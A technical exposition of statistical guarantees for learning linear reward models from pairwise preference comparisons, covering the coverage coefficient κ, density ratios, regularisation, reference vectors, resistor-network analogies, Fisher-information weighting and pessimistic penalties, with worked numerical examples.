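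In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove a guarantee for comparison data with general reward functions. Their coefficient depends on the class of possible rewards, the comparator policy and a baseline policy. Their bound on the lost reward grows with the square of this coefficient, while the bound of Zhu and colleagues is proportional to κ.

### How κ compares with density ratios

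The error form of κ leads directly to an upper bound in terms of density ratios. Let q be the distribution of the compared pairs. Let p be the distribution of pairs in which one response comes from the policy π and the other from a baseline whose average features are v, so that z(π) is the average of x under p. For every w,

|w·z(π)| = |E_q[ (p/q)·(w·x) ]| ≤ √E_q[(p/q)²] · √E_q[(w·x)²],

where the inequality is again Cauchy-Schwarz. Dividing by the last factor and maximising over w gives

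κ(π)² ≤ E_q[(p/q)²].

The right-hand side is the mean squared density ratio over the data. It equals the average of p/q under p, so it is never more than the largest density ratio. In *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024) study an average ratio of this kind and note that it is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions, up to a constant shift.

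κ² can equal the mean square of the density ratio. For example, one prompt might have a baseline response with features (0, 0) and two other responses, A with features (1, 0) and B with features (0, 1). Labellers compared A with the baseline 990 times and B with the baseline 10 times. For a policy that always gives B, the density ratio is 100 on the 1 per cent of comparisons that include B and 0 on the rest. Its mean square is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which is also κ² for the target (0, 1).

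Suppose there is also a response with features (0.9, 0.05). A policy that always gives this response has an infinite density ratio, because the response never appears in the data. The policy's κ² is 0.81/0.99 + 0.0025/0.01 = 1.07, so κ is about 1.03. If the reward is linear in the features, the comparisons of the other responses determine the new one's reward almost as well as if labellers had compared it hundreds of times.

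The same gap appears in long texts, even when there are no unseen responses. Suppose two language models differ slightly in word choice, so that the mean squared density ratio is 1.05 at each word, independently of the other words. For a 200-word response, the mean squared ratio is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, so the inequality guarantees only that κ is at most about 130. If the models' responses have similar features on average, κ itself may be below 1.

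The advantage of κ depends on the linear model. A density ratio limits the error for every possible reward function, because it assumes nothing about how the rewards of different responses are related. But if the reward of the unseen response depends on something that φ leaves out, its κ of 1.03 does not reflect the resulting error.

Even the inequality can fail for a measure that averages individual norms. Zhao and colleagues show that neither their measure nor the largest density ratio bounds the other up to a constant factor. In their examples the learner observes rewards directly, so the covariance is that of single responses and v = 0.

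One example has three responses, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The data policy gives the third response with probability 1/C and the optimal policy gives it with probability 1/2, so the largest density ratio is C/2, which grows without limit as C increases. The average of D² still stays below 12, because the third response's features are the sum of the other two, which the data cover well.

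The other example gives each of 101 responses its own feature. The data policy produces one response 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 0.1 per cent of the time. The optimal policy divides half of its probability equally among 50 of the rare responses and the other half among the remaining 51 in the data's proportions. The largest density ratio is 10, but the average of D² is about 527. In general, this average exceeds the largest density ratio by a factor of order d. κ averages the features before taking the norm, which gives a squared norm of only about 5.3.

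Zhao and colleagues also leave open which of the two measures determines how hard their problem is, where the policy is penalized for departing from a reference policy. The number of samples their method needs grows with the average of D², while their lower bound on the number any method needs grows with the largest density ratio.

For estimating the value of one given policy, the evidence favours averaging features. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe the squared norm of the policy's average features as the tightest known measure for that task with linear functions. In a one-step problem with observed rewards, they bound the error of the estimated value by a multiple of

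‖φ̄(π)‖_Σ⁻¹ · √(log(1/δ)/n),

where Σ is the covariance of the single responses in the data. This bound has no factor of √d, because it concerns a single policy chosen in advance. The confidence radius f contains d because it must cover every direction at once, including whichever one matters for the policy that the learner eventually picks. Once the number of features is fixed, the dependence on the policy is the same in both bounds.

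A feature-based measure can sometimes bound a density-based one. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy assume, for problems with several steps, that the probabilities of the next state are linear in the current features. Under the best possible data distribution, the average density ratio at one step is then at most the number of actions times the best possible squared feature coverage at the previous step. In a language model the actions would be whole responses, which are far too numerous for this bound to be useful.

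### Reference values

A policy has κ at most 1 if its average features match those of one side of the compared pairs and v is the average of the other side. The vector z is then the average of the differences xᵢ. For every w, the size of the average of w·xᵢ is at most the root mean square of w·xᵢ, so the ratio in the error form of κ cannot exceed 1. This holds however the responses in each pair are assigned to sides. For example, a policy that matches the labellers' preferred responses on average has κ ≤ 1 when v is the average of the rejected ones. If one model wrote both responses and the sides are random, the two averages are nearly equal and κ is close to 0.

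Individual pairs usually have much larger norms than their average does. The mean of their squared norms, which appeared in the proof of the estimation error bound, is exactly d when λ = 0, so the root-mean-square norm is √d. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, the squared norm is 1.01 for 990 pairs and 100 for the other 10, so the mean is 2, the number of features. With 4,096 features, a common width for the last hidden layer of a language model, √d is 64. If a policy's average departure from the reference were as large as the difference between the two responses in an ordinary pair, its κ would be about 64. A κ of 30 or 40 in such a model is therefore not enough to conclude that the policy has moved outside the range of the data.

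The number √d is also the smallest worst-case norm that any choice of data can achieve. Suppose the set of possible feature differences is fixed, and we choose what share of the comparisons each one receives so that the largest norm in the set is as small as possible. The mean squared norm over the chosen comparisons is always d, and the largest squared norm cannot be smaller than the mean, so the largest norm is at least √d.

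Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some choice of the shares of comparisons given to each difference attains a worst-case κ of √d. The shares that do so maximise the determinant of Σ_D. Moving a small fraction ε of the comparisons to a difference x changes the logarithm of the determinant by about ε(xᵀΣ_D⁻¹x − d). At the maximum, this change cannot be positive for any x in the set, so xᵀΣ_D⁻¹x is at most d for every such x. In the example, splitting the comparisons 500 and 500 instead of 990 and 10 gives κ = √2 ≈ 1.41 for every target of length 1. This lowers the worst case from 10 but raises κ for the target (1, 0) from 1.0.

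Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy use the theorem to show that a suitable data distribution keeps the squared feature coverage, κ², at or below the number of features, d, for every policy. Density ratios have no such limit. With 1,000 possible pairs, any data distribution gives at least one pair a probability of 1/1,000 or less, so the largest ratio is at least 1,000 for some policy. If 10 features describe those pairs, a suitable distribution keeps κ² at or below 10 for every policy.

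All these values require the compared pairs to differ along every feature direction. A dataset with fewer comparisons than features cannot meet this condition, so λ must be positive. The mean squared norm then becomes the sum of μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ) over the eigenvalues, which is roughly the number of eigenvalues larger than λ. If 100 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are much larger than λ and the rest are much smaller, the root-mean-square norm is about 10 instead of 64.

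### Changing the units of the features

With λ = 0, κ does not depend on the units of the features or on how they are combined. Replace every feature vector φ with Aφ, where A is an invertible matrix, and apply the same change to v. The differences become Axᵢ, the comparison covariance becomes AΣ_D Aᵀ, and the target becomes Az. Therefore

(Az)ᵀ(AΣ_D Aᵀ)⁻¹(Az) = zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z.

Multiplying the second feature in the example by 10 changes the difference in the 10 rare comparisons to (0, 10) and raises the second eigenvalue from 0.01 to 1. The target (0, 1) becomes (0, 10), so κ = √(100/1) is still 10. Neither eigenvalue is small now, although the dataset contains the same information. A small eigenvalue matters only in proportion to the target's component along its eigenvector.

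Amortila and colleagues (2026) criticise a measure based on the smallest singular value of the matrix that their algorithm inverts, partly because multiplying all features by a constant can change it arbitrarily. In a one-step problem, this matrix is the covariance of the data's features. Such a measure also does not depend on the policy. In the example's original units, the smallest eigenvalue of 0.01 implies only that κ is at most 10 for every target of length 1, although κ is 1.0 for (1, 0). A large smallest eigenvalue is necessary for estimating all the weights accurately, but not for estimating one policy's value.

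A positive λ breaks the invariance, because λI adds the same amount in every direction regardless of the features' units. With λ = 0.01, κ for the target (0, 1) is 7.1 before the change of units and 9.95 after it. When λ is positive, only rotations and reflections of the features leave κ unchanged. The confidence radius depends on the units even at λ = 0, because its factor γ comes from the product of L and B, which rescaling can change even though every reward gap stays the same. Limiting the reward gaps directly would avoid this.

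### What λ does

Adding λI to Σ_D has the same effect on the matrix as adding nλ imaginary comparisons along each feature axis, each with a difference of length 1, while still dividing by n. In the error form of κ, the denominator becomes

√[ (1/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ)² + λ|w|² ],

so a reward error that no compared pair could reveal still has a nonzero denominator if its weights are large. The expansion in eigenvectors has μⱼ + λ in place of μⱼ. This hardly changes the terms with μⱼ well above λ, but it caps the others. No policy can have a κ above |z|/√λ.

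Imaginary comparisons add no information, and the term λB² in the confidence radius offsets them. The table below illustrates this by adding a third feature to the example, one on which the two responses in a pair never differ. Let B and the theorem's unspecified constant be 1, and let s = (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n), the part of f² that shrinks as data accumulate. Zhu and colleagues' suggested value is λ = s, which gives f = √(2s). The table shows κ, with f·κ in brackets, for a target of length 1 along each axis. Each row has 100 times as many comparisons as the row above, in the same proportions.

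| s and λ | Common direction (μ = 0.99) | Rare direction (μ = 0.01) | Absent direction (μ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 (0.14) | 7.1 (1.0) | 10 (1.41) |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 (0.014) | 9.95 (0.14) | 100 (1.41) |
| 0.000001 | 1.0 (0.0014) | 10.0 (0.014) | 1,000 (1.41) |

In the common and rare directions, κ approaches its value at λ = 0, and the bound on the lost reward eventually falls by a factor of 10 from one row to the next. In the absent direction, κ grows as 1/√λ while the radius shrinks in proportion to √λ, so their product stays at √2. No other choice of λ could bring this product below 1, by the earlier argument about directions that no pair tests.

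In *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, Amortila and colleagues use a similar device for density ratios, replacing p/q with p/(q + εp), which can never exceed 1/ε. Their bound on the average of a function with values between 0 and B then gains an extra term, εB times the capped coverage. If the data miss a policy's choices completely, the capped coverage is 1/ε and the extra term equals B, so the bound is no better than what was known without data.

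Because λ caps κ, a small κ can come from a large λ instead of good data. With d = 100, δ = 0.05, n = 10,000, B = 1 and γ = 0.105, the suggested λ is about 0.93, equivalent to some 9,300 imaginary comparisons along each axis. A target of length 1 in a direction with no data at all then has a κ of about 1.04, which looks like excellent coverage. The radius is about 1.37 in the same units, and its product with κ is again 1.41. A reported κ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing λ. A simple check is to recompute κ with a λ ten times smaller. If κ rises by a factor of about √10, the original value was small because of λ, not the data.

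## Comparisons reveal only differences in reward

A preference label depends only on the difference in reward between two responses. If every reward rose by 10, labellers would choose each response with the same probability as before. The same holds if the increase varies between prompts, provided that both responses in each pair answer the same prompt. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward, however many are collected, whereas numerical ratings would shift with it.

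This limit affects the method in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026), which maximises the expected reward of one group of people while keeping that of a second, protected group above a threshold. Suppose the protected group's expected reward is 1.2 and the threshold is 1. Subtracting 0.5 from all of that group's rewards changes none of its preferences, but it lowers the expected reward to 0.7, below the threshold. The threshold is therefore meaningful only if someone has fixed the zero of the reward scale by means other than comparisons. Latham and Moharrami note that a minimum improvement over a baseline policy would not depend on the zero, although it is a different requirement.

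The same applies to coverage, because Σ_D contains only feature differences. κ therefore describes what can be learned from the comparisons only if its target is also a difference. Subtracting the reference vector v from the policy's average features gives such a difference.

### Choosing the reference vector

Zhu and colleagues show why v matters with one prompt and two responses, a with features (1, 1) and b with features (1, 0). Every comparison is between these two. The first feature cancels in their difference, so Σ_D has a 1 in the lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. With v = (0, 0), a policy that always gives a has

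κ = √[1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)].

κ is about 10 at λ = 0.01 and about 100 at λ = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 0. If v is instead set to the features of b, (1, 0), the target becomes (0, 1) and κ = 1/√(1 + λ), which never exceeds 1. The data and the policy are the same in both cases. The 1/λ term comes entirely from the weight of the first feature, which no comparison tests and which does not affect the choice between a and b.

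Subtracting a constant vector v can change which response a pessimistic learner picks. Zhu and colleagues remark that the subtraction does not change the resulting policy, which is true of a learner that picks the highest estimated reward. Suppose the estimated gain of a over b is 0.3, with f = 0.5 and λ = 0.01. With v = (1, 0), the pessimistic value of b is 0 and that of a is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.995 = −0.20, so the learner picks b. With v = (0, 0), both responses receive a penalty of about 5 for the untested first feature. Their penalties differ by only 0.025, so the learner picks a. This poor choice of v makes the guarantee useless and also removes most of the effect of pessimism on the learner's choice. With v = (1, 1), the learner again picks a, this time because a is the default and the data provide no reason to switch to b.

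κ stays finite as λ approaches 0 exactly when the target is a weighted sum of the compared feature differences. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. This works well with a single prompt, where v is the feature vector of the response that labellers saw most often.

The rule can fail when there are many prompts. Suppose one feature is 1 for every response to a programming question and 0 for every other response, and 60 per cent of prompts are programming questions. The feature cancels in every comparison between responses to the same prompt. Its average is 0.6 under any policy, but its value in the most common feature vector may well be 1. The target then has a component of −0.4 in an untested direction, and κ is at least 0.4/√λ, or 40 at λ = 0.0001. Subtracting a baseline policy's average features over the same prompts is safer,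 because anything that depends only on the prompt then cancels. The algorithm in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) does this by subtracting the reference policy's expected reward before taking the minimum over the confidence set.

### Coverage of a policy and its reference together

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, include a reference distribution in their definition of coverage. Their rewards need not be linear, and their labellers may compare whole trajectories (sequences of situations and actions), the shortest being a prompt with its response. The algorithm keeps a confidence set of every reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one. It scores each policy by its expected reward minus that of the reference distribution, using the function in the set that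 makes this difference smallest, and picks the policy with the highest score. Zhan and colleagues subtract the reference's expected reward because the confidence set limits the error in the difference between two rewards but not the error in a single reward.

For a candidate reward function r, let G(r) be the amount by which r understates the target policy's gain over the reference. Let D(r) be the root-mean-square error of r's reward gaps on pairs drawn from the data distribution. The coefficient of Zhan and colleagues is

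C = max over r of G(r)/D(r),

or 0 if no candidate understates the gain. This closely resembles the error form of κ. However, G(r) counts only errors that undervalue the target, the only kind that a pessimistic learner's guarantee has to allow for. The maximum also runs over the permitted reward functions alone, while κ allows errors of any size in any direction of feature space.

For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues compute D(r) on the actual dataset and show that C is then at most

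‖φ̄(π) − φ̄(reference)‖_Σ_D⁻¹,

which is κ with λ = 0 and v set to the reference's average features. Like κ, the coefficient is zero when the target and the reference coincide, whatever the data. A policy can therefore have a low coefficient because the data cover it well or simply because it resembles the reference. Zhan and colleagues point out that this property is peculiar to preference feedback. With observed rewards, even the value of the policy that produced the data is something the learner must estimate.

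The recommended reference is the distribution of responses on one side of the compared pairs. The learned policy is then guaranteed to be at least as good as whatever produced those responses, and C is at most the square root of the largest density ratio between the target and the other side of the pairs. If the reference distribution is unknown, the average over the responses in the dataset can replace it, but this adds an error on the order of √(log(1/δ)/n). For 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the added error is about 0.017, ignoring constant factors.

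### Comparisons as a network of resistors

When each response has its own feature and shares none with the others, κ² is an effective resistance, as in the earlier example with A, B and C. The effect of adding comparisons is easier to follow if every single comparison counts as a resistor of one ohm between its two responses. Let R be the effective resistance between the target and the reference, which is the voltage needed to drive a current of one ampere from one to the other. Then

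κ² = n·R.

The variance of an estimated reward gap follows the same arithmetic as electrical resistance. Averaging a hundred labels for one pair divides the variance by a hundred, just as a hundred one-unit resistors in parallel have a joint resistance of 0.01. If labellers compared A with B and B with C, but never A with C, we can estimate the gap from A to C by adding the other two gaps. The variances of those two estimates then add, as resistances in series do.

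Suppose four responses form a chain, A–B–C–D, with 100 comparisons on each link. Each link has a resistance of 0.01, so R between A and D is 0.03. With n = 300, κ² = 9 and κ = 3. Adding 100 direct comparisons of A with D creates a parallel path with a resistance of 0.01, which lowers R to 0.0075. Since n is now 400, κ² = 3 and κ = 1.73. The error in the estimated gap between A and D is proportional to √R, so it falls by half. Spreading the same 100 comparisons evenly over the three original links would have reduced the error by only 13 per cent.

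New data can also raise κ. If the extra 100 comparisons all go to the middle link of the original chain, R falls from 0.03 to 0.025, but n grows by a third, so κ² rises from 9 to 10. The estimate still improves, and so does the guarantee, because the confidence radius f falls by more than κ rises. R = κ²/n is therefore a better measure than κ alone for comparing datasets of different sizes.

The layout of the graph matters more as the number of responses grows. The table gives κ for ten responses, with the comparisons divided evenly among the links.

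| Layout | κ between the two responses |
|---|---|
| Chain, one end to the other | 9 |
| Star, centre to any other response | 3 |
| Star, between two outer responses | 4.2 |
| All pairs compared | 3 |

Comparing every response with one common response (a star) does as well as comparing all pairs if the common response is the reference. In this case, the rule of thumb for v gives the best available reference.

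In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) prove that the overall accuracy of the estimated qualities depends on resistance. They fix a graph, assume k comparisons on each link, and fit the log-ratios of wins to losses by least squares. For large enough k, the relative error is at most of order √(b²Ω/k), up to logarithmic factors, where Ω is the largest resistance between any two items when each link is a one-ohm resistor, and b bounds the ratio of the highest quality to the lowest. They also show that no method can do better than √(Ω′/k), up to a constant, where Ω′ is the average resistance.

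For a chain of m items, their bound grows like √m, while the best earlier bound they cite grows like m². That earlier bound depends on the graph's spectral gap, which measures how well connected the graph is as a whole. For a star, their bound does not grow with m.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) had already made the Laplacian central to the problem, and Zhu and colleagues describe their bound on the estimation error as a generalisation of that paper's first theorem. Shah and colleagues show that the squared error in the norm defined by Σ_D is proportional to d/n for every connected graph. The graph's layout matters only when they measure the ordinary squared distance between the estimated and true scores, for which their upper bound is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ_D.

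They also compare preferences with numerical scores and find that the errors depend in the same way on the numbers of items and measurements, apart from constant factors. Comparisons can't identify the zero of the scale, but they aren't inherently much less informative about which item is better. Which method works better depends on how noisy people's scores and choices are.

If nobody compares B with C, the chain splits in two. No current can flow from A to D, so R is infinite. Adding the same amount to the rewards of C and D leaves the probability of every label unchanged, so the data may determine the gap between A and B very precisely without providing any information about the gap between A and D.

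Labellers usually compare responses to the same prompt, so a language model dataset would split into pieces like this if responses to different prompts shared no features. The split would be harmless if the baseline answered the same prompts, because each response would then be in the same piece as the baseline response it is measured against. Shared features can also connect the pieces, because comparisons on one prompt then give information about rewards on another.

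With v = 0, the current would enter at A and have nowhere to leave. Zhu and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both require the weights to sum to zero. When there is one prompt and each response has its own feature, this only sets the zero of the reward scale, and setting v = 0 then measures each response's reward relative to the average over all responses. For general features, the condition is an assumption about θ* that rules out some rewards a linear model could otherwise express.

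### Close contests and lopsided ones

Comparisons vary in how informative they are, which the resistor picture has so far left out. The information in a label about the size of the reward gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins. This is the Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, and it equals the factor σ′ from the curvature of the loss.

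| Reward gap | Probability that the better response wins | Information per label | Labels worth one label on a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 14 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 101 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 5,507 |

At a reward gap of 6, labellers prefer the worse response about once in 400 comparisons, and at a gap of 7 about once in 1,100. Distinguishing the two gaps takes thousands of labels, although a handful is enough to show which response is better.

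The most useful pairs differ a lot in their features without either response being almost certain to win. Two nearly identical responses are close to a tie, but their features hardly differ, so the label gives little information about any weight. For a single feature with a weight of 1, the information about the weight is the squared feature difference times p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins. It is highest at a difference of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92 per cent of the time.

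For the same reason, intermediate responses help to measure a large gap. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 8 and the budget is 100 labels. If labellers compare the two directly, the worse response never wins in about 97 of 100 such datasets, and the estimated gap is then the largest that the limit B allows. The large-sample formula gives a standard error of 5.5. With two other responses spaced evenly between them and a third of the labels on each adjacent pair, the standard error falls to 1.2.

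Lemma 3.1 replaces σ′ everywhere with its lowest possible value, γ, so its result does not depend on which comparisons were close. At LB = 5, γ is about 0.000045, as in the last row of the table. The formula printed beside the lemma mistakenly has LB in the exponent instead of 2LB, which would give 0.0066. The number of comparisons needed for a given guarantee grows with 1/γ², so this error understates that number by a factor of more than 20,000. Latham and Moharrami, who set L = 1, use the correct exponent, 2B.

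The size of γ depends partly on the range of rewards one assumes. Zhan and colleagues put all rewards between 0 and a maximum r_max, so no gap can exceed r_max, and their version of 1/γ grows like e^(r_max). With r_max = 5 it is about 150, compared with 22,000 for rewards that may lie between −5 and 5. Some limit is necessary. Shah and colleagues prove that without one, the worst-case error in the estimated scores is unbounded.

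### Weighting comparisons by their information

A sharper analysis keeps the actual weight of each comparison. Replace Σ_D by the Fisher information matrix

H = (1/n) Σᵢ σ′(θ*·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

and take the length of the target in the norm of H⁻¹. With many comparisons, the standard error of the policy's estimated gain is this length divided by √n. Zhu and colleagues prove the underlying result, that the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information.

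Since σ′ lies between γ and 1/4, the weighted length lies between 2κ and κ/√γ, whereas the bound of Zhu and colleagues contains κ/γ. If most of the comparisons are close, the weighted length is near the lower end and the exponential factor nearly disappears. Even at the upper end, the factor at LB = 5 is 148, compared with 22,000 in the bound of Zhu and colleagues.

In the resistor picture, a comparison now has a resistance of 1/[p(1 − p)], which is 4 for a tie and 57 for a gap of 4. If, in the original chain, A ties with B, C ties with D, and B is better than C by 4, the total resistance from A to D is 0.04 + 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.65, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.80. The middle link accounts for 88 per cent of the variance, although it has as many comparisons as each of the others. Treating every comparison as if it were as lopsided as the middle one, and dividing by γ as in the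 lemma, gives 9.8 instead of 0.80, before including constants and the factor for dimension.

*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves an offline guarantee of this kind. Its algorithm reads the dataset once, updates the weights after each comparison, and builds a matrix from the curvature of the loss at the successive estimates, so it doesn't need to know θ*. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is √d times the length of the target, reference vector included, in the inverse norm of this matrix, with no separate factor of 1/γ. (The paper writes κ for 1/γ, as do several others, so its κ is unrelated to coverage.) Because the matrix is never smaller than γ times the ordinary one, the worst case improves from 1/γ to 1/√γ, which is a weaker but still exponential dependence.

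Other recent offline results keep some version of γ. Latham and Moharrami's main confidence radius contains it, although they also derive a refinement based on the Fisher information. The offline preference bound in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has separate constants for the comparison model over the whole range of possible rewards.

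*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, 2026) goes further and avoids an unfavourable dependence on 1/γ in its guarantees for general classes of reward functions. The paper concludes that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards. But its learner works online and selects each pair itself, so it can move on to comparing good responses with similar rewards, whereas an offline learner is limited to the pairs in its dataset.

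Some offline datasets make the exponential factor unavoidable. Suppose labellers compare each of two good responses, A and B, with the same terrible response 1,000 times. A's reward is 8 higher than the terrible response's, and B's is 7 higher. On average, the terrible response wins about 0.3 times against A and 0.9 times against B, so the 2,000 labels give almost no information about whether A or B is better. Fifty direct comparisons of A with B would almost certainly show which is better.

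With B as the reference, A has κ = 2, so the ordinary coefficient suggests good coverage here. But with Fisher weights, the standard error of the gap between A and B is about 2.0, twice the gap. Unlike κ, however, H depends on the rewards, so a first estimate of H requires some labels or an earlier reward model. That estimate is least reliable for the most lopsided pairs, because the labels barely determine their gaps.

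## Averaging features over prompts before or after taking the norm

The coefficient κ averages a policy's features over all prompts and then takes the norm of that average. Other papers take a norm for each response and then average the norms or their squares. Papers call all of these quantities coverage or concentrability, but they can differ widely for the same data and policy. Learners that penalise different ones can choose different policies.

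For a prompt s, let z_s be the features of the policy's response minus those of a baseline response to the same prompt. The average of z_s over prompts is z(π), and M is again Σ_D + λI.

| Quantity | Formula | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the average, κ | ‖E z_s‖_M⁻¹ | Zhu and colleagues; Zanette and colleagues |
| Average norm | E ‖z_s‖_M⁻¹ | Jin and colleagues |
| Mean squared norm | E ‖z_s‖²_M⁻¹ | Zhao and colleagues |

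Zanette, Jin, Zhao and their colleagues work mainly with observed rewards, so they use the features of single responses in place of z_s and their covariance in place of Σ_D. The squared norm in the last row is the linear case of D², the error ratio introduced earlier. When each prompt-response pair has its own feature, D² is one divided by that pair's share of the data. For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues point to heuristics that approximate D².

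If the norm is taken before averaging over prompts, the baseline must be a response to the same prompt. In the earlier example, where a feature marks programming questions, subtracting the baseline's average of 0.6 from every response removes this feature from the policy's average but not from any single response. Each response keeps a component of 0.4 or −0.6 in a direction where the two responses in a comparison never differ. At λ = 0.0001, the average norm is at least 48 for any policy.

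### The order of the three quantities

After taking the square root of the mean squared norm, we have

‖E z_s‖_M⁻¹ ≤ E ‖z_s‖_M⁻¹ ≤ √( E ‖z_s‖²_M⁻¹ ).

Both steps use Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The left-hand step follows because a norm is convex by the triangle inequality. Squaring is also convex, so the square of the average norm is at most the mean squared norm, and taking square roots gives the right-hand step. Without the square root on the mean squared norm, the right-hand inequality can fail. For example, if every response has norm 0.5, the mean squared norm is 0.25, which is below the average norm.

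The left-hand step is an equality when all the vectors z_s point the same way, and the right-hand step when they all have the same norm. Gabbianelli, Okolo and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*, give the total gap for single responses. In the present notation it is

E ‖z_s‖²_M⁻¹ − κ(π)² = E ‖z_s − z(π)‖²_M⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the variance of the features across prompts, measured in the norm defined by the data. The gap is therefore larger when the policy's departure from the baseline varies more from prompt to prompt.

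Take 100 equally likely prompts, each with its own feature. For each prompt, labellers compared a response that has a 1 in that feature with a baseline response that has only zeros, and they compared every pair equally often. Σ_D is then the identity matrix divided by 100. A policy that never gives the baseline response has an average of 0.01 in every feature. With λ = 0,

κ² = 100 × (100 × 0.01²) = 1,

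so κ is 1. Each single response has a squared norm of 100 × 1² = 100, so the average norm is 10 and the mean squared norm is 100. With m prompts in place of 100, the three values are 1, √m and m.

With 10,000 comparisons in total, each prompt has 100. If the two responses are nearly tied, the standard error of the reward gap is about 0.2 for one prompt but 0.02 for the average over all prompts, because the errors are independent and partly cancel. The norm of 10 measures how well the data determine one prompt's gap, and κ = 1 how well they determine the policy's value.

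The mean squared norm of 100 in this example is the number of features, and the compared pairs themselves have the same value, so it is not a sign of bad coverage. Gabbianelli and colleagues discuss a ratio that avoids this dependence on the number of features. It is the largest value, over all possible errors w in the weights, of the mean of (w·z_s)² under the policy divided by the mean of (w·xᵢ)² over the data. In the example this ratio is 1. In general it is at least κ² and at most the mean squared norm, and the mean squared norm is at most d times the ratio.

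### What a per-response penalty assumes

A learner can be pessimistic about each response separately by scoring it as θ̂·z_s − f·‖z_s‖_M⁻¹, the lowest gain that any weights in the confidence ellipsoid give it. The earlier proof then bounds the lost reward by 2f times the comparator's average norm, instead of 2f·κ.

In the example with 100 prompts, let f = 0.1. The ellipsoid allows an error of 1.0 on one prompt and none on the others, or an error of 0.1 on every prompt, but not an error of 1.0 on every prompt. The per-response penalty is still 1.0 on every prompt, because it is computed with the worst weights for each prompt separately. A joint penalty, f·κ, uses one set of weights for all prompts, so it is 0.1.

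Part of this tenfold difference comes from the radius, which is large enough to cover all 100 features at once, though a per-response penalty doesn't require that. We can instead apply the error bound of Zhu and colleagues to each prompt separately, with one feature, 100 comparisons and a failure probability of 0.05/100. With the constants set to 1, the penalty per prompt is √((1 + 7.6)/100), or about 0.29, which is about three times the joint penalty instead of ten. This reduction is easy to obtain here because the prompts share no features.

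### Choosing responses one at a time or all together

The per-response penalty is much easier to use. Each response has a fixed pessimistic score, so the learner picks the best response to each prompt without considering the others. This remains true if the learner must also stay close to a reference policy. Zhao and colleagues subtract a multiple of D from each estimated reward to get a pessimistic reward ĝ(s,a), and their policy then has a closed form:

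π̂(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · exp(η·ĝ(s,a)),

where π_ref is the reference policy and a larger η allows larger departures from it.

With a joint penalty, the best response to one prompt can depend on the responses to other prompts. Consider a maths prompt and a history prompt, equally likely, and two features, accuracy and length. The estimated weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for length. The compared responses often differed in accuracy but seldom in length, so Σ_D has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. Let f = 0.1 and λ = 0. Each prompt has one alternative to the baseline response:

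- for maths, 0.4 units more accurate and one unit longer;
- for history, 0.1 units less accurate and one unit shorter.

| Responses changed from the baseline | Estimated gain | Pessimistic gain, joint penalty | Pessimistic gain, per-response penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maths only | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| History only | −0.05 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.135 | −0.85 |

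The per-response learner keeps the baseline for both prompts, because the unknown weight of length could outweigh any gain in accuracy. The joint learner changes both responses, which leaves the average length the same, so any error in the weight of length cancels across the two prompts. It can therefore guarantee a gain of 0.135 over the baseline.

To get this guarantee, the joint learner picks a history response that is worse than the baseline by its own estimate, only to offset the risk it takes on maths. The guarantee also depends on the mix of prompts. If maths prompts made up 75 per cent of the total, the lengths would no longer cancel, and the pessimistic gain of the same policy would fall to −0.23. A per-response learner chooses a response other than the baseline's only if the lower bound for that response is positive, so its policy is at least as good as the baseline for any mix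 of prompts, as long as the true weights lie in the ellipsoid.

Zhu and colleagues describe pessimism informally as discounting responses that are rare in the data, which fits a per-response penalty better than the joint one in their algorithm. For language models, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, turn the joint penalty into a correction to the reward of each response. In the present notation, the corrected reward is

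θ̂·φ(s,a) − (f/κ(π)) · φ(s,a)ᵀM⁻¹z(π).

This is the response's reward under the worst weights for the current policy. The correction has the form of a per-response penalty, but it changes with the policy because it contains z(π), the whole policy's average departure from the reference responses. It can also be a bonus. If the current policy changes only the maths response, the worst weights are about 1 for accuracy and −1 for length. Under these weights the shorter history response gains 0.90 over the baseline, although its estimated gain is −0.1.

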